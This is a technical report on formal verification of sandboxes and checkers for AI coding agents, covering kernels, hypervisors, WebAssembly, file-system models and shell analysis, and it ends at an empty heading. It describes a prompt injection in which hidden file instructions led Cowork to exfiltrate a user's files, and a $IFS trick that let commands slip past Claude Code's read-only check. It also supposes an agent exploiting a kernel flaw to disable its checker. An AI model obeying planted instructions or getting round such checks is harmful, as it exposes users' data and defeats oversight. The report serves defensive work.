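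Researchers are adding a defence called time protection. The kernel gives each program its own part of the larger caches. When it switches programs, it clears the small caches inside the processor core and waits until a fixed time before starting the next program, so the length of the switch reveals nothing about the previous one.

The defence depends on hardware support. Sison reports that the x86 and Arm processors tested lacked instructions for clearing some of this hidden state, so some channels could not be closed. An experimental RISC-V processor has the missing features. Sison's *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (2026) describes a central step of the planned proof, which is to show that every address the kernel touches on a program's behalf belongs to that program's partition. According to Sison's *Where are we with Time Protection* (2026), verification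 of time protection for communication between partitions remained to be done in September 2026.

### What was proved by late 2026

The available guarantees depend on the processor and the kernel's settings. The table gives the strongest results for the standard version of seL4:

| Processor | Code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | Proved |
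| 64-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | Proved in 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit x86 | Proved | No proof | No proof |

Many PCs and servers use x86 processors, and on those machines the argument about Ana's disk would lack its main theorem.

After Heiser's March 2026 overview, Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm and proved that the code of seL4's real-time version matches its specification on RISC-V. The corresponding Arm proof was under way. The real-time version can limit how much processor time each task uses, which would stop a busy agent from taking the time its checker needs.

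All these proofs apply to a kernel running on a single processor core, although work on a multicore version is in progress. CertiKOS, another verified kernel, already has a proof for several cores. seL4 controls access with capabilities, whereas all other verified kernels, according to Heiser, use access-control lists, which record who may use each object. Under such lists, an attacker can trick a privileged service into using its own permissions on the attacker's behalf. Capabilities avoid this form of the problem because a request must present a specific capability, but Ana's checker can still approve the wrong request.

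The first seL4 proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines to verify about 8,500 lines of C, or more than 20 lines of proof per line of code. The project spent about nine more person-years on reusable tools and libraries. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines, most of them written by hand.

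Changing the kernel can also take a lot of work. One early addition made up less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke assumptions used throughout the kernel. A new call that combined existing ones took less than a person-week. Heiser adds that the effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as large would take about a hundred times the work. A similar proof for all of Linux is therefore very unlikely unless AI-written proofs greatly reduce the effort.

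seL4 stays small by leaving out the file system, the network software and nearly all device drivers. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, adds such services as small, isolated components. Its driver for one Ethernet controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux version. Heiser expects its verification to finish in 2027.

LionsOS is meant for embedded devices, while a coding agent usually needs Linux programs. A designer can run a copy of Linux inside the agent's component, and the integrity theorem then limits what that copy can do to the rest of the machine. But seL4 treats the copy as one component, so if the agent should have access to only some of the files inside it, the Linux kernel has to enforce that restriction.

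## Sandboxes, virtual machines and how much of them is proved

Most agents run on Linux, which has several ways to restrict a program. They restrict different things, and nobody has proved that the Linux code enforcing them is correct.

| Mechanism | What it confines | What proofs cover |
|---|---|---|
| Namespace | Which files, processes and network connections a program can see | Not the Linux code behind it |
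| System-call filter | Which kernel calls a program may make | The filter's own rules, if someone checks them |
| Landlock | Which directories a program may use | Not the Linux code behind it |
| Container | A combination of the above, on the host's kernel | The same as its parts |
| Virtual machine | Memory, processor and devices, with a separate kernel inside | Parts of some hypervisors |

*Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex combines these on Linux. Codex cuts off the network by starting a command in a namespace with no network connections. When it allows some traffic, it uses a filter to block direct network calls, so the traffic has to go through a proxy.

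A filter can read the numbers a program passes to a system call but not the memory they point to. A program deletes a file by passing a pointer to its pathname, so a filter can forbid all deletions but can't enforce Ana's rule about /home/ana. Filters are short programs written in a simple language called BPF. Researchers have built automatic verifiers for BPF, so an engineer could prove which calls a filter allows, but that proof wouldn't cover the kernel code that carries out those calls.

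The type of sandbox is a poor guide to how much a program inside can reach. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, tested five products in their default settings for access to 14 kernel features, each linked to a known family of attacks. Programs could reach 5 of the features in gVisor, which handles system calls in a substitute kernel, and 11 in Daytona, which uses containers. They could reach 7 in E2B, which uses small virtual machines, but 12 in Arrakis, which also uses virtual machines. A program that can reach a feature can't necessarily exploit it. An attacker who takes over a virtual machine's kernel also still has to get out of the machine, whereas Daytona's sandboxes run directly on the host's kernel.

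### Copy Fail

Copy Fail, the Linux flaw that Moon and Varshney cite, shows the danger of sharing a kernel. The security company Theori disclosed it on 29 April 2026. According to CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)*, it affected kernels released since 2017 and let an ordinary program take full control of the system. A program that was only allowed to read a file could change the kernel's copy of it in memory. The file on disk stayed the same, so tools that compare checksums missed the change.

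An agent on such a kernel could take full control, stop Ana's checker and delete the thesis, no matter how good the checker's model and rule were.

Containers gave little protection because they share the host's kernel, which had the flaw. Schneier notes in *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* that the default system-call filter in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, did not block the attack. CERT/CC says a virtual machine's own kernel could also have the flaw, but an attacker couldn't use the flaw directly to break out to the host. A checker outside the virtual machine would therefore have kept working.

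Theori's researcher found the flaw with help from an AI-based analysis tool, so a capable agent might find others like it.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly (Wasm) is a portable instruction format that compilers can produce from C, Rust and other languages. Its specification defines the effect of every instruction mathematically, whereas Linux has no such specification.

A simple Wasm module has one block of memory, and its addresses are positions within that block. If the block is L bytes long, an instruction that reads or writes n bytes starting at position i succeeds only when i + n ≤ L, and otherwise the program stops. No instruction refers to memory outside the block, and return addresses are stored elsewhere, so a program cannot overwrite them to redirect itself. Under the specification, a module can affect anything else, such as Ana's disk, only by calling a function that its host has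 provided.

For these rules to protect anything, they must define what happens in every state a valid program can reach. Type soundness guarantees this through two theorems:

- **Progress:** a well-typed state has finished, has stopped with an error, or can take another step.
- **Preservation:** every step from a well-typed state leads to a well-typed state.

By induction, a valid program never reaches a state whose behaviour the rules leave undefined. *CT-Wasm* (2018) extends an earlier machine-checked proof of type soundness, which took about 8,600 lines in Isabelle. *A Program Logic for First-Order Encapsulated WebAssembly* (Watt, Maksimović and colleagues, 2018) presents a machine-checked logic for proving what individual Wasm programs do, and uses it to verify a small library for storing sorted data.

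The specification can also be tested. *Wasm SpecTec* (2023) describes a tool that generates mathematical, prose and runnable versions of the specification from one source. The runnable version passed all 23,778 applicable tests in the official suite.

Isolation doesn't make a module's code correct. *Cage* (2024) points out that a program compiled to Wasm can still corrupt data within its own memory. If the host lets it delete files, a corrupted program might delete the wrong ones.

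### From WebAssembly to machine code

A compiler translates Wasm into machine code and has to insert the memory checks. One missing check can break the isolation. There are two main ways to deal with this risk.

The first is to check the compiler's output. VeriWasm, described in UCSD CNS's *Building a Safety Verifier for WASM* (2020), examines the finished machine code and tries to prove that it stays inside its sandbox. It splits isolation into simpler properties and checks each one. If the code passes, nobody has to trust the compiler. The researchers proved the checking algorithm in the proof assistant Coq, but users still have to trust its implementation. They ran VeriWasm on 101 programs from Fastly, a company that runs customers' code on its servers, and the median check took six and a half minutes. That is acceptable for a program installed once, but slow for an agent that keeps writing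 large new ones. Short scripts should take much less time, since VeriWasm checks about ten functions a second.

The second way is to prove that the compiler itself is safe. *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (2022) compares two designs. vWasm is a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output stays inside the sandbox. This is a narrower property than correct translation, because output that computes the wrong answer can still be confined. vWasm took about two person-years to build. rWasm took about one person-month because it translates Wasm into safe Rust and relies on the Rust compiler to enforce memory safety, which makes that compiler part of the trusted base. rWasm also produces faster code than vWasm.

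Common Wasm engines have only some of these assurances. According to *TrustMee* (2026), researchers have formally verified the rules that the compiler in Wasmtime, a popular engine, uses to select machine instructions. A separate checker, which developers test continuously on random programs, validates how the compiler assigns values to registers. *TrustMee* still has to assume that the compiler and engine as a whole are correct.

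Wasm's core specification leaves out file and network access, which the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) supplies. *Empowering WebAssembly with Thin Kernel Interfaces* (2023) explains that WASI uses capabilities, so a program can open files only within directories that the host has opened for it. If Ana's host opens only /srv/shop, the program has no capability for /home/ana, but the WASI implementation must still stop the program from reaching that directory through the link at `build`.

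*WaVe* addresses this layer with a verified implementation of WASI. The proof shows that calls to the operating system preserve the module's memory isolation and stay within its permitted files and network connections. It depends on Linux matching the researchers' description of what each system call does, which is a substantial assumption after Copy Fail.

Together, a checked compiler and a verified WASI layer come close to a proved sandbox above the kernel. But a coding agent mostly runs existing Linux programs, such as Git, Python and package managers, and many of them need features that WASI lacks.

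### Firecracker

A virtual machine can run those programs unchanged. The processor confines the guest (everything inside the virtual machine) to the memory the hypervisor assigns it. A monitor program on the host supplies simulated disks and network cards. E2B and Amazon's Lambda service both use Firecracker, a monitor written in Rust.

Amazon's engineers check parts of Firecracker with Kani, a tool that turns Rust code into a logical formula for a solver. An engineer writes a small test program, called a harness, in which some inputs can take any value. Kani checks all those values at once. *Using Kani to Validate Security Boundaries in AWS Firecracker* (Kani team, 2023) describes 27 harnesses, which took about 15 minutes to run and checked every change to the code.

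One group covers the limiter that stops a guest from using more than its share of a disk or network. The limiter creates tokens at a fixed rate, and each token pays for one byte. If a token takes r nanoseconds to create and d nanoseconds have passed, the number of new tokens n should satisfy:

> 0 ≤ d − n × r < r

The limiter should create exactly as many whole tokens as the elapsed time allows. Kani found a case that broke this rule. With r = 1.5 and d = 11, the limiter correctly created 7 tokens, which take 10.5 nanoseconds. But it rounded this down to 10 when it updated its clock, so the guest could use the remaining half a nanosecond twice. In some settings, a guest could exceed its limit by up to 0.01%. The engineers' earlier proof by hand missed the problem because it also contained a rounding mistake.

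Another harness covers the queue through which a guest sends requests to its simulated devices. The guest can write anything into this shared memory, so the harness fills it with arbitrary bytes. Kani then checks that Firecracker notifies the guest whenever the device standard requires it. The engineers fixed the addresses of the queue's parts and assumed a valid layout to keep the formula manageable. The bytes also stay the same while the code runs, although a real guest could change them.

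These checks found five bugs in the limiter and one in the queue code that let a guest crash Firecracker as it started. None of these results proves that a guest cannot escape. In April 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) reported a flaw in an optional part of Firecracker that might let a guest run code on the host under certain conditions. The guest could trigger it by changing a queue's settings after the device had started. The queue harness used fixed addresses and didn't examine this case.

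Firecracker also relies on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that controls the processor's virtualization features. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) moved the security-critical work of KVM into a small core and proved that the whole hypervisor is secure even if the code outside that core misbehaves. Their proof applies only to this modified version, not to the KVM in standard Linux.

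### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon used a similar division for its own cloud. The Nitro Isolation Engine is a small program beneath the company's main hypervisor on servers with its Graviton5 processors. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the main hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and when they run, but it can no longer access their memory directly. It must send requests to the isolation engine, which checks each one.

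The engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust and proved three kinds of property in Isabelle:

- **Functional correctness:** each verified operation finishes and does what its specification requires. For example, if a virtual processor asks to be switched on when it is already running, it receives a particular error code and nothing else changes. This proof also rules out crashes and memory errors.
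- **Integrity:** an operation on one virtual machine leaves the private state of every other virtual machine unchanged.
- **Confidentiality:** an observer learns nothing about a virtual machine's private state beyond what the specification allows.

The confidentiality proof considers pairs of states that an observer cannot tell apart. It requires that the observer still cannot tell them apart after the same operation runs on both, except by differences that the specification permits. For example, two machines might both have 0 in their public register, while one has 0 in its private register and the other has 1. A program that sets the public register to 1 only when the private register is 0 would let the observer distinguish the machines, so it would fail the test.

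The proofs for Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine cover only part of it, although Amazon calls it the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Mulligan (2025) announced the project in *Nitro Isolation Engine* and said the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". Becker, Chong, Dockins and colleagues (2026) repeat that phrase in their conference summary, *Nitro Isolation Engine: Formally Verifying a Production Hypervisor*, but report that the proofs cover the main operations for managing virtual machines, power control, some utilities and part of the handling of memory faults and other exceptions. The management of PCI devices, such as network cards, and the virtual interrupt controller were still to be verified. By then the models and proofs had reached about 330,000 lines.

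Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs assume the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs. Until it does, outsiders have to rely on Amazon's description of the theorems.

### What agent products use

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three ways of containing Claude. On claude.ai, Claude runs code in gVisor on Anthropic's servers. The coding agent Claude Code uses operating-system restrictions, through bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Cowork, a product for office work, runs code in a full virtual machine on the user's computer.

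According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex also uses bubblewrap and Seatbelt, and its limits apply to every program that a command starts. Users can turn these limits off with the "danger-full-access" setting. For developers who build their own agents, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends isolated computing environments such as virtual machines.

Both companies claim that these sandboxes enforce limits regardless of what the agent intends, but they don't offer formal proofs. Anthropic defends gVisor and system-call filters on the grounds that skilled attackers have been trying to break them for years. It reports that these components and the hypervisors have been dependable, while its own software has failed. In one case, hidden instructions in a file led Cowork to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network proxy allowed the upload because the destination was Anthropic's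 own service. Proving the hypervisor correct would not have prevented this, because the data left through a permitted route.

A sandbox may also cover less of a product than users expect. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* says that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not the agent's other built-in tools or the separate tool servers it connects to. To cover those too, a user has to run all of Claude Code inside a sandbox.

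### Judging a claim that a sandbox is verified

A cloud provider might tell Ana that her agent runs in a formally verified sandbox because its servers use the Nitro Isolation Engine. She should first ask which property the engineers proved, which in this case is isolation between virtual machines. If she copies /home/ana into the agent's virtual machine so that the agent can use her notes, it can delete her thesis without violating any theorem. The integrity proof is relevant to her rule when the thesis is in a different virtual machine.

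She should then ask which component the proof covers and what else the agent can reach. The agent also uses disks and network cards, and the proof did not yet cover how the engine manages PCI devices. The provider's own file-sharing service or network proxy could connect the two virtual machines, and Amazon's theorems don't cover either.

A proof applies to a rented machine only if its assumptions hold there. These include assumptions about the compiler, the hardware, the software version and the settings. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that E2B's default setup for customers who host it themselves used a version of Firecracker that its developers hadn't updated for 399 days. A proof of a newer version would not apply to it, and no proof of a hypervisor would reveal that an operator had connected a test machine to the internet by mistake.

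## Predicting file operations from a file-system model

An agent that works on Ana's website needs some of the files on her machine, and a hypervisor can't distinguish between files inside a virtual machine. To decide whether a call would damage a file, the checker needs a file-system model that covers how her machine handles every call that changes files.

### Why files are hard to model

POSIX, a standard for Linux, macOS and similar systems, uses English to describe file calls such as `open`, `rename` and `unlink` (which removes a file's name). In *SibylFS*, Ridge, Sheets and colleagues (2015) turned this description into a formal model, compared the model with real systems, and found several kinds of complications.

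Paths follow irregular rules. Linux sometimes accepts the path `f.txt/` even though `f.txt` is not a directory. A trailing slash, or an option to the call, can change whether the system follows a symbolic link at the end of the path. Hard links give some files several names, so the files on a disk don't form a tree. Each step of a lookup also depends on permissions.

A call can also have several correct results. If a program tries to rename a file onto a directory that isn't empty, POSIX allows three errors, and the program gets whichever one the system checks for first. A directory listing may come back in any order, and an entry that another program adds or deletes during the listing may or may not appear. This affects commands like `rm -r`, which list a directory to find out what to delete.

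Finally, systems differ from POSIX and from each other, sometimes in ways that affect data. When a program opens a file for appending and then requests a write at a particular position, POSIX requires the system to use that position, but Linux writes at the end. POSIX also requires a call that returns an error to leave the disk unchanged. FreeBSD broke this rule in one case, where a failed `open` replaced a symbolic link with a new file. A checker that treats failed calls as harmless would miss this change.

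### How SibylFS represents a call

SibylFS is about 6,000 lines of logic, with variants for POSIX, Linux, OS X (now macOS) and FreeBSD. Its state has one table of directories and one of files, each indexed by references. A reference identifies a file independently of its name, so two names can lead to the same file. The state also records each process's working directory, open files and user, and the members of each group.

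For each call, the model first resolves every path to a directory, another kind of file, a missing entry in a known directory, or an error. It then computes what the call does to the resolved objects. This separation keeps the rules about slashes and links in one place.

The central function, `os_trans`, takes a state and an event and returns the finite set of possible next states. An event is usually a process making a call, the system carrying it out, or the call returning a value. In the notation used earlier, (s, a, s′) is in T exactly when s′ is in `os_trans(s, a)`. The model makes all the relevant error checks side by side and allows any error that one of them could raise.

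To check a recording of a real system, SibylFS tracks every state the system might be in. It starts with S₀, which contains only an empty file system, and for each event aᵢ computes:

> Sᵢ = the union of `os_trans(s, aᵢ)` over all s in Sᵢ₋₁.

The model accepts the recording if the last set isn't empty. An empty set means the model can't produce what the real system did.

One test creates the directories `emptydir` and `nonemptydir`, puts a file in the second, and tries to rename the first to the second. The rename has to fail because the target contains a file. The model allows the errors EEXIST (the target exists) and ENOTEMPTY (the target isn't empty), so it creates a next state for each. The two states differ only in the error that the call will return. On Linux, Ridge and colleagues ran this test on SSHFS, which gives access to files on another machine, and got EPERM (operation not permitted).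 Neither state matches, so the set of possible states becomes empty. SibylFS reports the mismatch, lists the two allowed errors and continues as if the system had returned one of them, so it can check the remaining calls.

A wrong error code doesn't endanger Ana's files, but it could mislead a checker that examines a plan in advance, because a program may respond differently to EPERM than to ENOTEMPTY.

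### What conformance testing shows

Conformance testing means running a real system many times and checking that the model allows each result. Ridge and colleagues ran 21,070 test scripts on about 40 configurations of operating systems and file systems. They wrote some scripts by hand and generated most from properties of the paths, such as whether a path ends in a slash or contains a link, with at least one test for every possible combination of these properties. This generated about 2,500 scripts for `rename` alone, while the standard POSIX test suite has around 50.

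A full run takes less than five minutes. On one Linux machine, running the scripts took 152 seconds and checking the results took 79. An earlier model of the internet protocol TCP needed about 2,500 processor-hours to check around 1,000 recordings, because its checker had to search for hidden choices that could explain each recording.

On standard Linux with the ext2, ext3 or ext4 file system, the model accepted all but nine of the 21,070 recordings, and most of those nine failures came from the test setup. This is good evidence that a compact model can describe what these systems do, but weaker evidence about new cases, because the researchers revised the model whenever a test revealed behaviour they had left out. When they first tried OS X, about 5,000 tests of `open` failed, and it took them four to six weeks to work out why the results differed.

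The tests cover 98% of the model, excluding lines that can't be reached or that describe other platforms. This figure doesn't measure how much of the kernel's code the tests ran, and it can't reveal behaviour that the real system has but the model lacks, which is the dangerous gap for a checker. For instance, the tests assume that a file's exact name doesn't matter, but a file system could treat a name like `.snapshot` specially.

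The tests also found serious bugs. On OS X, a program that deleted its own working directory and then tried to create a file there could send the OpenZFS file system into an endless loop. Nobody could then stop the program or shut down the machine.

### What SibylFS leaves out

| Left out of the model or its tests | How it could matter for an agent |
|---|---|
| Calls that run at the same moment | Another program may change a directory in the middle of a lookup |
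| Newer calls such as `openat` and `unlinkat` | Common commands use them, including `rm` on Linux |
| Special files | Writing to a disk's device file can change any file on that disk |
| Full disks | A program may empty a file and then have no room for the new contents |
| Crashes | A file may end up with neither its old contents nor its new ones |

A checker can block the agent from accessing special files, but it can't sensibly block `unlinkat`, so an engineer would have to add that call to the model. Ridge and colleagues expect this to be straightforward. The tests also largely skip timestamps, but these matter less because few safety rules depend on them.

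Simultaneous calls are harder to handle. SibylFS lets calls from different processes overlap, but each call takes effect in a single indivisible step, as the MIT CSAIL lecture notes *SibylFS* point out. A real lookup follows a path one directory at a time, and other programs can rename things in between, so the lookup can reach a file that the full path never named at any moment. T has no transition for this outcome, so the model is not an over-approximation on a busy machine. The checker could pause other programs, or let the agent work on a private copy of the files, as the monitor built by Hempel and colleagues does.

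SibylFS has changed little since 2015, according to the lecture notes, but researchers still use it as a reference. *Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing* (Giantsidi, Delignat-Lavaud et al., 2026) cites it as the formal definition of correct POSIX behaviour for 21 calls, and notes that it doesn't cover what survives a crash. In *Towards verified file systems*, Giugliano (2018) added timestamps to SibylFS and found that the number of possible states grew explosively.

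### Comparing two file systems

*Metis* (Liu, Adkar and colleagues, 2024) tests a file system against a trusted reference file system instead of a formal model. It makes the same calls on both, then compares the return values, the errors and a summary of each disk's names, contents, structure and permissions. Any difference may be a bug.

The reference, RefFS, is under 4,000 lines of C++. Liu and colleagues compared it with ext4 for a month, over more than three billion operations, and found no difference. This is some of the best evidence that file systems are tractable to model, since a small program matched a mature file system in everyday use. But the comparison covered only 15 kinds of operation that change files, run one at a time and without crashes. With RefFS as the reference, Metis found 12 potential bugs in five other file systems, including one that had been there for 16 years,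 and developers confirmed five of the 12.

Metis can't detect a mistake that both file systems share. A checker could use RefFS to simulate an agent's calls, but a simulation gives only one result per call, while a sound check has to consider every result the real system might produce.

### File systems with proofs

Some researchers have written a file system and its proof together, so the model doesn't have to be inferred from tests. *Using Crash Hoare Logic for Certifying the FSCQ File System* (Chen, Ziegler and colleagues, 2015) presented the first file system with a machine-checked proof that covers crashes.

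A file system is crash-safe if, after a crash and a restart, it recovers to a state that its specification allows. An ordinary Hoare triple for `rename` relates the directory tree before the call to the tree after it, so it doesn't cover a power failure that occurs after the new name appears and before the old one disappears. To verify the FSCQ file system, *Certifying a File System Using Crash Hoare Logic* extends the triple with a crash condition, which covers every state in which the call might stop, and a recovery procedure that runs after the restart.

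FSCQ first writes the planned changes to a log on the disk, then adds a record that commits them, and finally copies them to their final places. After a crash, the recovery procedure finishes the copying if the commit record is there and discards the log if it is not. If the machine crashes again during recovery, the procedure starts over. Once it finishes, the tree is either t or t′, so a checker has two outcomes to consider for a rename, however many disk writes the call involves.

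Without such a proof, a crash can have effects that no model of individual calls would predict. In *Verifying a high-performance crash-safe file system using a tree specification*, Chen, Chajed and colleagues (2017) cite an ext4 flaw, undiscovered for six years, in which two optimisations together let data leak from one file into another after a crash. Their own file system, DFSCQ, adds a precise specification of `fsync`, the call a program uses to make sure its changes have reached the disk. FSCQ could not postpone disk writes until such a call and did not support multiple processors. FSCQ's proof also leaves out the Haskell software needed to run it, and verified file systems have had bugs too.

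In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified the whole kernel of xv6, a small teaching operating system, including its file system, against a detailed model of the processor, memory and disk. AI agents wrote the proofs. The proof covers crashes and simultaneous calls on several processor cores. Its specification of `open` treats each part of a path as a separate step, which allows for changes that other programs make between steps.

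One part of the proof failed because of a real bug. A program working in a deleted directory could crash the kernel by following `..`. A similar situation made OpenZFS hang.

The specification is useful to a checker because it covers every step the file system can take, as long as the hardware model is right. But xv6 has far fewer features than Linux. It has no file permissions or symbolic links, so the link at `build` that endangered Ana's thesis couldn't exist there.

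### Can these calls change anything outside a directory?

Suppose the agent may change only what is in /srv/shop, and that /home/ana is on the same file system. The checker fills in a SibylFS-style state from the disk. It then finds O, the set of all files and directories that can be reached from the root without going through /srv/shop. Every step has to satisfy this rule:

> for every x in O, the contents of x in s′ are the same as in s.

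A directory's contents are the names in it and the objects those names lead to. Deleting /srv/shop itself would therefore break the rule, because it removes a name from /srv.

The agent proposes three calls from inside /srv/shop:

| Call | Effect if it succeeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir("out")` | Creates a directory in /srv/shop | Pass |
| `link("/home/ana/thesis.tex", "out/draft.tex")` | Gives the thesis a second name and leaves its contents alone | Pass |
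| `truncate("out/draft.tex", 0)` | Empties the thesis | Refuse |

Like SibylFS, the checker computes sets of possible states. But it does so before any call has run, so it has no return values to narrow the sets and must keep every allowed outcome, including failures. The sets don't necessarily grow quickly, because on Linux a failed call normally leaves the files unchanged.

The path in the third call contains no symbolic link and leads to an ordinary file in /srv/shop, so a checker that only resolved paths would allow the call. This checker rejects the call because both names lead to the same file reference, which is in O. If the agent copied the thesis instead of linking to it, the same three-step plan would pass.

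That answer applies to one sequence of calls from one starting state. For xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved a theorem that covers any program run in a sandbox they added, which blocks six calls, including `open`, `link` and `unlink`. The theorem implies that the program can modify files only through file descriptors it inherited. A file descriptor is a handle for an open file and works much like a capability. The sandbox removes the need to predict where a path leads, but the program can't open any files itself, even to read them. Compilers and Git open files constantly, so on Ana's machine the checker still has to predict individual calls, using a model of Linux that researchers have tested but not proved correct.

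## Predicting what a shell command will do

A file-system model can predict the effect of a call such as `unlinkat`, but a coding agent rarely makes such calls directly. It writes a line like `rm -r "$out"/*`, and the shell, the program that interprets command lines, turns this into a program name and a list of arguments. A checker that intercepts shell commands has to work out that name and those arguments before it can use a file-system model.

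### Why a command line has no fixed effect

The shell first rewrites the line through word expansion, which has four stages under the POSIX standard. In the first stage, it replaces `~` with a home directory, variables with their values, commands inside `$( )` with their output, and arithmetic with its result. It then splits the results into words at spaces, replaces patterns such as `*` with matching filenames, and removes quotation marks.

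Small details of this process can change what a command does. *Executable Formal Semantics for the POSIX Shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2020) gives an example in which the variable `x` holds the text "a b". The command `ls $x` lists two files, a and b, while `ls "$x"` looks for a single file with a space in its name. With `rm` in place of `ls`, leaving out the quotation marks would delete the wrong files. Expansion can also have side effects, because the shell has to run the command inside `$( )` to get its output. So `echo $(rm thesis.tex)` deletes Ana's thesis, although `echo` only prints text.

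Attackers can exploit a checker that reads a command line before the shell expands it. The shell splits words at the characters listed in the `IFS` variable, so an attacker can write `$IFS` where the checker expects a space. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in versions of Claude Code before 1.0.93 that could let harmful commands use this trick and abbreviated options to pass a check meant to allow only reading.

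After expansion, the shell usually starts another program, such as `git` or `rm`, and the rules of the shell language don't determine what that program does. The command's effect also depends on the working directory, the variables, the files on the disk and the list of directories where the shell looks for programs.

### Smoosh, a formal model of the shell

Greenberg and Blatt's Smoosh defines the shell language as a series of small steps. Each step takes a state and a command and produces a new state and whatever remains of the command. The two central functions, one for expansion and one for running commands, total 1,034 lines. Smoosh also covers the built-in commands that POSIX requires, such as `cd`.

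Smoosh can run as an ordinary shell, so the researchers could run 418 tests from the official POSIX suite on it. It failed none of them, while the widely used bash failed 4 and dash, the default shell for scripts on Debian and Ubuntu, failed 20. This is good evidence that the shell language itself is practical to model.

However, an agent's commands usually run in bash or dash, which can behave differently from Smoosh. The POSIX text on the shell describes behaviour as "unspecified" 70 times and "undefined" 17 times, and Smoosh generally implements only one behaviour where the standard allows several. Greenberg and Blatt explain in a 2019 preprint that one such case is a line that sets a variable and redirects output but has no command name. An example is `dir=$(cat path.txt) > path.txt`. Smoosh redirects first, which empties the file before `cat` reads it, so `dir` ends up empty. Bash sets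 the variable first, so `dir` gets the file's text. A checker based on Smoosh would therefore predict the wrong value for bash, and a later `rm -r "$dir"` would delete a directory missing from the checker's prediction.

Smoosh can also run on a simulated operating system, but there it cannot run external programs. It tracks file names but not file contents, and when the next step depends on an unknown value, it follows only one possibility. Greenberg and Blatt suggest connecting it to SibylFS, which would give it a much better model of files. Programs such as `rm` would still need their own models.

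### Finding the Steam bug

Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, add such models in SaSh, a tool that looks for dangerous effects in a shell script before anyone runs it. Their main example is a 2015 bug in the updater for Steam, Valve's game platform, which deleted users' files:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
# ... 342 more lines ...
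rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The first line is meant to find the directory that contains the script. `$0` holds the name the user started the script under, such as /opt/steam/update.sh, and `${0%/*}` cuts off the last slash and everything after it. The script changes directory to /opt/steam, `echo` prints that location, and the shell stores it in STEAMROOT. The last line empties the directory to make room for a new version.

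If the user starts the script as `update.sh`, the name has no slash, so nothing is cut from it. The script tries to enter `update.sh`, which is a file, so `cd` fails. `&&` runs `echo` only if `cd` succeeds, so nothing is printed and `STEAMROOT` is empty. The last line becomes `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything the user has permission to delete.

SaSh finds this bug by symbolic execution, which means running a program on unknowns instead of concrete values and collecting the conditions under which each path is taken:

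1. SaSh doesn't know how the user will start the script, so it treats `${0%/*}` as an unknown string.
2. At `&&`, it splits the analysis in two. If `cd` succeeds, STEAMROOT equals the new working directory. If `cd` fails, STEAMROOT is empty.
3. At `rm`, it looks up a description of the command and marks the paths in its argument as deleted.
4. It uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied, to find out whether the deletion could avoid critical locations such as / and /home. If `cd` failed, it cannot, so SaSh reports that an empty STEAMROOT may cause the deletion of `/*`.

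SaSh found the bug in the full 450-line updater in 4.8 seconds. The researchers then added a test so that the last line runs only if STEAMROOT isn't empty. This test contradicts the condition from the failed `cd`, so SaSh no longer gave the warning.

### Commands, files and expansion in SaSh

The description that SaSh looks up is a command specification, which works like a Hoare triple but has separate postconditions for success and failure. These are some of SaSh's specifications in simplified form:

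| Command | Expected beforehand | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cat p` | p is a file | Something has read p | No change |
| `rm p` | p is a file that something has read | p is gone | No change |
| `rm -r p` | p is a directory, or a file that something has read | p is gone | No change |
| `test a = b` | Nothing | a equals b | a differs from b |

The condition about reading helps SaSh detect data loss. For example, if a script moves file `a` to `x.txt` and then moves `b` there too, the second move destroys the contents of `a` before anything has read them.

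Experts wrote the specifications by hand for a small set of commands. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) proposes generating them automatically from manuals and trial runs. If SaSh has no specification for a command, it assumes the command has no effect.

SaSh's symbolic file system is much simpler than SibylFS. It is a flat table of paths, each marked as a file, a directory or deleted. It doesn't record which directory contains which file, and it has no entry for symbolic links, so it can't represent the link from `build` to /home/ana.

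For expansion, SaSh records only the known beginning and end of the result and the smallest and largest number of words it could contain, rather than listing every possible string. In `rm -rf $1/usr`, the value of `$1` is unknown, but the result ends in "/usr". Because `$1` is unquoted, the result could be any number of words. If `$1` ends in a space, the shell produces "/usr" as a separate word and `rm` deletes that directory. An Apple iTunes updater that wiped users' drives in 2001 contained code of this kind.

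The number of paths is another problem. The Steam updater has 83 explicit branching points before the fatal line, which allow up to about 10²⁵ paths. SaSh therefore starts with a quick search that takes only one side of each branch, preferring the side with more potentially destructive commands. It spends at most a third of its time on this search before exploring more widely. In a Debian installation script with a 20-way branch inside a loop, SaSh found a dangerous deletion within 30 seconds. Without the quick search, it did not find the deletion in an hour.

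### How well SaSh finds bugs

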